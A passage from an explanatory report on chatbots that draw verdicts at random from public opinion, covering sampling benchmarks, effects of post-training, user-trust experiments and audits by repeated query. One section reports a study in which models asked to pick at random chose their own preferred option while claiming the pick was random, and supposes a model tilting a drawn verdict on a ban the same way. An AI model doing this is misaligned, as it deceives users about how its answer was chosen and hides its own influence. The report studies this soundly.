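GPT-4o is an old model, so Jang and colleagues repeated the artificial tests on several newer ones. The table gives total variation distances.

| Model | Separate answers, 70/30 target | Separate answers, average of five targets | List of 20 answers, average of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
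| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 did noticeably better than the others but was still far from a reliable sampler. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it produced 59 different numbers in 200 requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time.

Models also do poorly on harder tests. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) gave models 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or predicting the output of a program that uses chance. They made 100 separate requests for each problem and failed a model only if a statistical test found its answers wildly inconsistent with the correct distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems when answering without reasoning first. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a small open model, passed nearly 18%. Letting models reason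 first helped somewhat. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate request. When the models wrote many numbers in one reply, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions.

The odds can also depend on the language of the question, which defeats one of the main purposes of a draw. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports on simulated coin tosses in several languages. GPT 5.1's tosses were close to even in Chinese (54 to 46) but heavily lopsided in French and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but gave more heads than tails in French. If a chatbot with similar biases made its own draws about the fireworks ban, French-speaking and English-speaking residents would face different odds.

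More worryingly, the model's own preferences may decide the result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. In separate conversations, they asked the models which activities they preferred. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models picked the preferred activity more often, even when they had a clock they could have used as a source of randomness. Most replies presented the pick as random, including some where the summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had chosen its favourite on purpose.

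Leisure activities are a harmless subject, and Betley and colleagues did not test draws about political questions. But their findings should concern people who accept drawn verdicts as a way to limit the developer's influence. A model that leans towards a ban could support it in 90% of replies instead of 70%, while telling every user that the answer was chosen at random.

When newer models simulate behaviour, they also understate how much people differ. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models trained on behavioural data, but their predictions varied less than people's responses. None of these studies covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and the improvement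 from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggests the gap could narrow further.

### Why training for helpfulness narrows the answers

Developers first train a base model to predict text, and then turn it into an assistant in several further stages called post-training. The base model is usually the better sampler. Jang and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released a copy from every stage. The average distance from their five targets grew each time:

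| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Further training does not always make sampling worse. A version of another open model, Qwen2.5, trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, did slightly better than its base (0.17 against 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions did much worse (0.54). Jang and colleagues also applied varying fractions of the change that instruction training makes to a model's weights, and sampling got worse as the fraction grew. All these models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Because the training stages build on each other, the figures do not show how much damage each would do by itself.

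One proposed cause is that the people who rate replies prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives the text a higher probability. Suppose the reward for a reply includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of that probability, and that developers use the standard penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good replies, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

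π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and π(y) is the base model's probability of reply y. Since γ is greater than 1, common replies become more common, just as they do at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at about 0.57. With β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and a base model that said yes 70% of the time would end up saying it 99.7% of the time.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 became a worse sampler after training on example replies, before any training on preferences between replies. Jang and colleagues also found a large gap between the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B, whose developer says its post-training used only examples. Training on examples and rewarding a single best answer both favor repeated answers. The preference matching method discussed under social choice theory is one attempt to change that.

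Base models can also sample public opinion poorly, however. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In the sampling test, each model answered in its own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The base models' answers were at distances of 0.25 to 0.27 from the public's, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained versions. By this measure, the base models barely beat giving every option equal odds, which would have scored 0.27. They did better on the Wasserstein distance because their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

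The post-trained versions also exaggerated differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, making them about twice as large as in the survey, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their surveyed size. Post-training generally helped when the task was to write out the distribution. The largest open model improved from 0.22 to 0.19, and Claude Opus 4.6, for which no base version is available, scored 0.14.

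### Several views in one reply

These tests mostly require a single choice, but a chatbot asked about fireworks in ordinary conversation can write several paragraphs. Replies that long can vary less without presenting fewer views. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's raw version usually took one side of a controversial question, while its assistant version usually gave both. The assistant's replies were about eleven times as long.

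Lake and colleagues then checked whether the assistant had dropped anything useful. They compared its replies to open-ended questions with five replies from the raw model, and had GPT-4 judge how much of each raw reply the assistant's reply covered. The raw replies that contained something new were mostly unhelpful, such as irrelevant text. The assistant's single long reply largely covered the useful points that had been spread over several raw replies. They interpret this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

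If that holds for the fireworks ban, Ana and Ben would get similar replies instead of opposite verdicts. However, Grief-Albert and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which post-trained models still left out some human views on open questions.

### Described answers and given answers

A model that describes opinion well may still contradict its description when it answers. *Speak vs. Know* compares models' descriptions with their answers on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. Three open models had to answer as a typical member of each population. On 37% of the questions, the option that a model said had the largest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. A chatbot with this inconsistency might tell Ana that most residents favour the ban and, in another conversation, tell Ben that the answer is no.

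The descriptions were not clearly better than the next-token probabilities at identifying the most popular option. Both scored between 0.75 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The descriptions were better at matching the spread of opinion. Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are divided, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the descriptions, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the next-token probabilities. The descriptions were slightly too even, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. One of the three models, OLMo-3.1-32B, was trained on almost no Mongolian text, yet its description fitted Mongolia better than all but one of the 66 populations. Opinion in Mongolia happens to be spread almost evenly, so a vague description fits it well.

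*Speak vs. Know* proposes mixing the two distributions, with just enough weight on the next-token probabilities to make the top answers agree. Across six models and three sets of questions, agreement rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from human opinion grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful to a researcher who wants one summary of how a model behaves, but it makes little sense for a chatbot meant to reflect a town's opinions, because it moves accurate odds towards the answer the model is most likely to give.

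### Training a model to draw

Developers can also train the sampling itself. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on about 1,000 Pew questions, rewarding it with a strictly proper logarithmic score for matching its next-token probabilities to the survey percentages. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance fell from about 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards. Choosing the best single temperature for the untrained model reduced it only to 0.17.

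Training on one topic also improved the model's match with opinion on nearly every other topic. Training on questions about politics, for example, improved the match on questions about trust in institutions. But the model did worse on almost all subjects in a general knowledge test. Jo trained a second copy on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most popular answers. That copy improved on the knowledge test but lost some of its creative ability. It broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines.

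Results from such training vary a good deal between models. *Demographic Pluralism* trains four models on survey results using one published method and reports the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Compared with a plain prompt, the training cut the distance from 0.33 to 0.22 for Mistral-7B but increased it from 0.39 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Another approach is to teach models to draw at random without reference to opinions. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for one random number from a stated mathematical distribution. In one version, they worked out the correct probability of every token. Suppose the number should be 12 with probability 0.5, 17 with probability 0.2 and 25 with probability 0.3, and each digit is a token. The first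 digit should be 1 with probability 0.7. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. In the other version, the models practised on numbers that software had drawn from the distribution.

Both versions cut the error on unfamiliar kinds of distribution, typically to between a quarter and a half of what it had been. The models also gave more varied answers to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic. This training would help a model follow an instruction to answer 70/30, but it would not determine what the proportions should be.

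### Drawing with an outside random number generator

A much simpler way to get a reliable draw, which Meister and colleagues recommended for simulations in 2024, is to have ordinary software make it. The system asks a model for the distribution or looks it up in a survey. When the distribution is 70% yes, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects yes if the number is below 0.7. The model then writes a reply that supports the selected answer. The software has to make the selection as well as supply the number, because models in Betley and colleagues' experiment still favoured the activities they preferred, despite the clock.

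This procedure follows the distribution it receives, so any remaining error comes from the description of that distribution. On a yes-or-no question, Claude Opus 4.6's distance of 0.14 would mean reporting 70% support as 56% or 84%. Jang and colleagues point out that the description can't be checked in advance for a population that nobody has surveyed.

A system that works like this has the 70% figure before it generates the random number. It could tell Ana that 70% of residents support the ban, but it uses the figure only to choose a yes or a no. The developer therefore can't defend the drawn verdict by saying that the system is unable to report the shares. The risk of error isn't a good reason to withhold them either, because an error in the distribution also affects the draw. If the chatbot reports 84% and labels the figure an estimate, Ana can compare it with a local poll, which she can't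 do with a bare yes.

A model trained to draw answers unaided might never output a percentage. Its developer could still find the shares by reading the next-token probabilities, as Jo did, or by asking the question 1,000 times and counting the answers. For a 70/30 split, the counted shares would usually be within three percentage points of the model's true probabilities. So the developer of any system that draws properly from a few fixed answers can also publish the shares with little extra work.

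The argument is weaker when nobody can list the possible answers. "Should the town ban fireworks?" has two main answers, but "What should the town do about New Year's Eve?" could have hundreds. An outside generator needs a list to choose from, which is why Baldelli and colleagues train models to draw answers themselves. Even without a full list, a system can report part of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several replies together with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. When they simply asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

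A chatbot that used this method for the New Year question would need to say whose views the percentages described, because web text is not a survey. Ana could then read the five or six most common proposals with an estimate of the support for each. Drawing from a described distribution with outside software is a sensible method for the pollster rehearsing a questionnaire on simulated residents, because she needs separate answers and nobody will mistake a random pick for advice.

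## Experiments with users: how people respond to answers that vary

Many people ask a chatbot a question once, read the reply and move on. If the chatbot drew its answer at random from public opinion, they have no other answer to compare it with. An experiment from ChatGPT's first weeks suggests that the answer will still influence them, and that most won't notice the influence.

### People who see one answer

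In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and some against it (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). However, the wording of the question also varied, which may be why the replies differed.

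The researchers kept three replies on each side and recruited 1,851 US residents. Each participant read one reply and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger onto the track. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

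The researchers assigned the replies at random and didn't tell the participants, who were therefore in much the same position as Ana. In both versions of the problem, participants who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. It may have slightly weakened the effect in the bridge version, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

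Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. Yet the judgments that participants said they would have made without advice depended on which reply they had read, so many had apparently adopted the reply's view and taken it for their own.

These results come from the 767 participants (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude the rest, but this could overstate the effect on a typical reader, because people who remember a piece of advice may be the ones it influenced most.

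Krügel and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough to protect users, but the only form of transparency they tested was telling people that their adviser was a chatbot. No participant learned that others were reading the opposite advice, as users would if an AI disclosed that it drew its answers at random.

### Where advice had no effect

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan with 1,814 people and added two practical decisions. One was whether to take 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year. The other was whether to have an operation from a male surgeon with 20 years of experience or a female surgeon with 30. GPT-4 wrote advice for each option, and the survey attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human expert.

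| Decision | Choice without advice | Effect of advice from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem, switch version | 50.5% approved of the sacrifice | Changed judgments in both directions |
| Trolley problem, bridge version | 22.5% approved of the sacrifice | No significant effect |
| Money now or later | 50.5% took the money now | Advice to wait worked, advice to take it now did not |
| Choice of surgeon | 21.6% chose the man | Advice to choose the man worked, advice to choose the woman did little |

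Expert advice had similar effects, except that on the money question it swayed people in both directions. Ikeda suggests that people may have distrusted an AI that recommended the smaller sum. Advice to choose the female surgeon could change few people's choices, since 78% already preferred her.

The figures without advice are a rough baseline, because they come from a separate group of 111 people who had answered all four questions in an earlier survey. The bridge result also conflicts with the American one. The baseline can't explain this, because the Japanese participants who read opposite advice did not differ clearly from one another either. The reason may be culture, as Ikeda proposes, or it may be that Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who remembered the advice, whereas Ikeda describes no such check.

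If the Japanese results hold more widely, they weaken one argument for drawing verdicts at random, which is that it keeps the balance of opinion steady. That is true only if a yes and a no are equally persuasive. Suppose 70% of the town supports the fireworks ban and 70% of replies say yes, matching public opinion exactly. If a yes persuades a fifth of the opponents who hear it and a no persuades nobody, then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 4% of the town, would change sides in one round, and opposition would fall from 30% to 26%.

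Ikeda also found that people who tended to struggle with decisions and worry about getting them wrong were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of this tendency raised the odds by about 35%. Trust in AI did not predict whether people reported a change. These results rely on people's own accounts of what they would have chosen without advice, which the American study found to be unreliable. Still, they suggest that a drawn verdict may have most influence on users who came to the chatbot because they couldn't make up their minds.

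### People who see several answers

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one GPT-4 reply to a question and, in other rounds, ten replies to the same question. One of the ten-reply rounds highlighted similar passages in matching colours. Participants had to imagine that they had asked the question on ten separate occasions. After each round they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the system, how human it seemed and the effort involved.

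The questionnaires showed no significant difference between seeing one reply and seeing ten, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The interviews are more informative. Several people treated agreement between replies as a sign of accuracy. One, who saw ten replies agree that Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, decided that the model had no idea what it was talking about, but admitted to being more inclined to trust a single reply.

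Agreement among replies can also mislead users. The puzzle is to work out which of three girls has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten replies, eight began by naming Keira, who is the eldest child in her family, so a user who trusted the most common answer would have been wrong.

When a chatbot draws its verdicts at random from public opinion, agreement between its replies measures only how lopsided that opinion is. If 95% of a population believes something, ten independent draws will all repeat it about 60% of the time. If opinion splits 70/30, all ten will agree only about 3% of the time. Users who judge reliability by agreement would therefore trust the chatbot most when it repeats a popular belief, even if that belief is false.

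Few users are likely to compare ten replies. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) watched five people check facts by generating several answers from the same model. None generated more than five answers per question, and one said that three matching answers would be enough to trust the model. At 70/30 odds, three drawn verdicts agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. A user who applied this rule to three answers would therefore trust the chatbot on the fireworks question more than a third of the time, and in about one in fourteen of those cases the verdict would be the minority's.

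The participants in that study also disagreed about how much inconsistency to accept. Two were willing to believe a claim if more answers supported it than contradicted it, while a third rejected any claim that a second answer contradicted. If a chatbot had a 70% chance of answering yes and a 30% chance of answering no each time, then after ten replies the first two would probably believe the yes and the third would almost certainly reject it. The same variation would therefore reduce some people's trust in the chatbot much more than others'.

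Swoopes and colleagues report that participants were more comfortable with disagreement when the replies gave advice. Four people read replies about how a senior engineer could balance work and life. One liked having more suggestions to choose from, and another complained that the advice conflicted. But a person could combine most of the suggestions, which included exercise, personal interests and fixed working hours. Ana couldn't do that with a yes and a no on a ban, so the result is weak evidence of how she would react to getting both.

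Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, found that people who read inconsistent answers rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better. This gain in understanding was clearest for people who read two passages. If the replies gave reasons, a user who compared a randomly drawn yes with a randomly drawn no might also learn more about the fireworks dispute than from either reply alone.

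### Noticing inconsistency and losing trust

The largest reported link between inconsistency and trust comes from a study of 31 graduate students at Purdue University. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, gave the students verbal reasoning questions and a chatbot to help with them, but the researchers were secretly sending prepared replies. Each student received short lists with emoji, long explanations, badly organised replies and vague ones.

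Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust, with a rank correlation of 0.617 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). Some of this correlation comes from the wording of the survey, which asked whether inconsistencies had affected their trust. Students who had noticed none had little reason to say that inconsistencies had reduced their trust.

The study also varied the style of the replies and not the verdicts. More students said their understanding had been affected by poor organisation (86%) than by inconsistency (48%). Neither noticing inconsistency nor losing trust was clearly related to how many questions the students got right. Srinivasaprasad and colleagues point out that users might therefore abandon a tool that is helping them. The study is only indirect evidence about drawn verdicts, but if a change of layout can make people doubt a chatbot,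 a change of verdict seems likely to do so too.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did as well as how they felt. They gave 308 participants eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

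Three of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

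The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment arose naturally in ChatGPT's text, and for only three questions, which people may have found easier to doubt for other reasons. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, in which the researchers controlled what each reply contained.

Users would not normally get this kind of warning from a drawn verdict. The reply telling Ana yes and the reply telling Ben no can each be coherent, because the contradiction is between them. Explanations may make the problem worse. In the experiment, adding an explanation to an answer without sources raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. A chatbot that argues fluently for whichever verdict is drawn would probably raise agreement with either one in the same way.

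Adding links to sources was more useful. When answers had no explanation, links raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. If an AI states what share of the public holds a view, the obvious source to link is the survey behind the percentage. There is no equivalent source for a randomly drawn "yes" given on its own, because no survey can show that the draw should have come out that way.

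Telling people how language models work may also make them more alert to contradictions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed participants short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up experiment with 604 people, those who watched the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent replies. This kind of explanation can help only users who encounter an inconsistency.

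### Learning whom to trust without knowing the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments that people who used a chatbot for a while learned to distrust it only when somebody told them the right answers.

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two options and one correct answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

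The first two experiments used GPT-4.5, and the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer after a conversation.

| Experiment | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
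|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants learned the right answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants learned the right answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participants did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce people's trust in the assistant. Its apparent advantage in the last row is not statistically significant. With feedback, people mainly lost trust in a bad assistant rather than gaining it in a good one, because they trusted the assistant from the start. They did so despite a general warning in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

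The assistant that was right half the time most resembles a chatbot that draws its verdicts at random. On a two-option question that divides the public evenly, a drawn verdict has a 50% chance of being right, whichever answer is true. Without feedback, participants followed this assistant as readily as the one that had always been right. The comparison isn't exact, because the assistant argued about a different question each time, so no participant saw it take both sides of the same question.

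In a survey at the end of the second experiment, participants reported fewer errors by the assistant when it had always been right. They seem to have had some sense of its accuracy but not acted on it. They were also better at resisting falsehoods on subjects they felt sure about. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood.

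Discussion seemed to help people tell true answers from false ones. In the part of the third experiment without feedback, the assistant's success over the first four conversations was 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones. When it sent only a one-line message naming an answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. People could evidently check an argument in ways they couldn't check a bare recommendation. On the fireworks ban, though, a chatbot can support either verdict with true statements about injuries or personal freedom. A user who checked every statement would find nothing wrong and still not know that the verdict had been drawn at random.

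A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants learned the right answers. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time overall, compared with 65% for the human advisers. Its past accuracy also mattered more. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, while the human advisers' rates were 51% and 45%. People can therefore lose a great deal of trust in an AI that makes mistakes, but only if someone reveals the mistakes to them.

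Nobody will announce the right answer to whether the town should ban fireworks. Jones and colleagues cite political matters that are never decisively resolved as a case in which users get no feedback at all. Ana could use the chatbot for years without learning anything that would justify trusting its verdicts more or less. If she compares answers with Ben, she will learn that the verdicts vary, which is useful, but she still won't know which of them was right.

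She may look for other signs, such as whether the chatbot agrees with her. Jones and colleagues describe earlier research in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Suppose Ana sides with a 70% majority on each of ten questions and Ben sides with the minority. On average, the chatbot will agree with Ana seven times and Ben three. If they judge its accuracy by how often it agrees with them, Ana will think it quite reliable and Ben will think it worse than a coin toss. Yet the chatbot used the same odds for both, and neither has learned anything about its quality.

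### Trust in replies with several views

Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should decline to take moral positions and, ideally, give the arguments on both sides with a caveat. Giving both sides would be an Overton-pluralistic reply, the main alternative to a random draw for someone who wants advice.

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people receive balanced information. Its chatbot, Infobot, offered eight articles on climate change. Four took the mainstream view and four opposed it, two of them by alleging a secret plot. Participants chose at least four headlines and read a summary of each article. The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who did not. The second compared 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about climate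 change with 35 who did not.

Both groups responded positively in both studies. Believers in conspiracy theories trusted the chatbot more, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The researchers think these participants were pleased to see their views on an equal footing with mainstream science, according to *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026). In the first study, both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and opposing articles, but the believers spent less time reading the mainstream ones.

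These results don't show that balance increases trust, because every participant used the balanced version. A one-sided Infobot might have scored just as well for being quick and easy to use. Participants also had to choose among separate articles and could select four that all supported the same view, whereas someone who reads a single two-sided reply will at least come across the other case.

Presenting the two views as equals may have won people's trust, but it also made the chatbot misleading. Dubey told Dolan that climate change "is not genuinely contested among scientists", and that presenting the views side by side risks giving fringe claims the same weight as the scientific consensus. People may therefore have trusted Infobot partly because of something that should have made them trust it less.

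Reporting the share of the public that holds each view would not solve this problem. The reader would mostly learn how many people doubt climate change, and she would still need to be told what climate scientists have found.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares how people respond, on the same contested question, to a randomly drawn answer, an answer they are told was randomly drawn, and a statement of what share of the public holds each view. Krügel and colleagues measured the influence of a single answer but did not tell participants that it could have been different. Swoopes and colleagues revealed the variation but gave no reason for it, so participants could read it as incompetence, knowledge or human-like variety. How people would react to being told "my answers vary because opinion in your town varies" is unknown. Some might find it fair. The coin-toss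 experiments suggest that many would object, but those participants were mostly judging how to allocate something scarce.

A stated share might also influence people more than a drawn verdict does. Someone who learns that 70% of her neighbours support a ban may go along with them, and every user would get that same push towards the majority view, whereas drawn verdicts would push some users towards it and others away from it. This is a reasonable argument for the draw, but the existing studies did not test it, because none measured the effect of telling people a percentage.

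An experiment could test all this by asking people for their opinion on a local dispute, randomly assigning each person to receive one kind of reply or no reply, and then asking for their opinion again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support, researchers would need almost 400 people in each group. Afterwards, they could show participants a reply in which the same chatbot gave somebody else the opposite verdict, and measure how much they still trusted the chatbot.

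The most telling comparison would be between two groups who both learn that 70% of residents favour the ban and that the chatbot picked its verdict at random. One group would see a yes and the other a no. The pick adds no information once people know the odds, so the two groups should end up with the same opinions. Any gap between them would measure how much a random verdict sways people who know how the chatbot chose it.

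## Audits by repeated query: what an outside checker can establish

An outside checker can measure how often each verdict appears by asking the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations. The checker would need a more carefully designed test to find out why the verdicts vary, and the developer's cooperation to find out whether the system drew a particular verdict fairly.

### How many times to ask

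A checker can disprove a claim that the answer never varies by getting one different reply, but can't prove it with any number of identical ones. If 5% of replies give the other answer, ten queries will still get ten identical replies about 60% of the time. After ten identical replies, a checker can say with 95% confidence only that the other answer appears less than about 26% of the time.

Suppose a developer says that its chatbot supports the fireworks ban in 70% of replies. In n independent queries, the share of yeses has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), and about 95% of such counts fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the checker needs

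n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 queries.

Comparing two audiences takes more queries, because chance affects both counts. Suppose the chatbot says yes to 70% of dog owners and 65% of fireworks sellers. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the checker needs

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,374 queries

from each audience. The same formulas give the other figures in the table.

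| What the checker wants | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing a verdict that appears 5% of the time | 59 |
| An estimate of a 70% rate to within 5 points | 323 |
| An estimate of a 70% rate to within 2 points | 2,017 |
| To detect 70% against 60% between two audiences | 354 each |
| To detect 70% against 65% between two audiences | 1,374 each |

These figures are for one question. A checker who compares two audiences on 100 questions should expect about five significant differences by chance, even if the chatbot treats both audiences alike. The formulas also assume independent draws. If the system stores one draw for each user, 1,000 queries from one account count as a single observation. If it makes one draw for everyone, the checker can't estimate the odds from any number of queries.

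### What repeated queries have found

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on another 13.9%, so it gave ten identical answers on 86.8%, up from 80.2% for GPT-3.5 a year earlier. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, reported the 72.9% as the share that got ten identical answers, which leaves out the hypotheses the model got wrong every time.

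These results imply that, across all 719 hypotheses, two replies from GPT-5 mini to the same hypothesis agreed between 93% and 97% of the time, compared with 58% for a chatbot that draws its verdict at 70/30 odds. These rates come from counting pairs of replies. If ten replies split 9 to 1, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, and if they split 5 to 5, 20 pairs do. Part of this consistency may come from a tendency to answer "true", since the model was right only 16.4% of the time when the original research had not supported a hypothesis.

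Chatbots can change their answers when asked the same political question again. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in new chats. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, varied its answers on 42.5% of 80 questions. By comparison, a chatbot with 70/30 odds on every two-option question would vary on 63% of them in three tries. The researchers then scored each chatbot on its most frequent answers, which they acknowledge hides the inconsistency.

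The most recent audit found much less variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus through their consumer apps. Each chatbot scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day gave an action opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different chatbots gave opposite signs 4.3% of the time.

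Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, so these figures leave out variation caused by changing the prompt. When the order changed between days, scores differed more. The averages also hide a few divided cases. Across all chatbots and days, 54% of scores for expanded parole and asylum admissions were positive, 29% were negative and the rest were zero. Vasilyev cites an older audit by Makhortykh and colleagues in which repeating prompts about the war in Ukraine changed the accuracy of the reply for up to 53% of them. Repeatability therefore has to be measured for each system and subject.

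### Why the same question gets different answers

A change of verdict can have several causes, and a checker needs a different test for each.

| Cause | What happens | How a checker can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate draw | Software selects a verdict at odds the developer has set | Inspect the developer's code or records |
| Ordinary decoding | The model picks each token at random | Fix the random seed, if the service allows it |
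| Numerical effects | Rounding differs with the load on the server | Rerun the model on software that rounds the same way every time |
| Silent update | The developer changes the model or its instructions | Repeat the same prompts every day and look for sudden steps |
| Tailoring | The reply depends on who seems to be asking | Vary the user and keep the question the same |

An auditor cannot tell a deliberate draw from ordinary decoding by counting replies. If 70% of replies are yes, the developer may have set the odds from a survey, or the model's probabilities may happen to give that result. Replies that matched survey results on many questions would be better evidence of a deliberate draw, but only the developer's records could confirm it.

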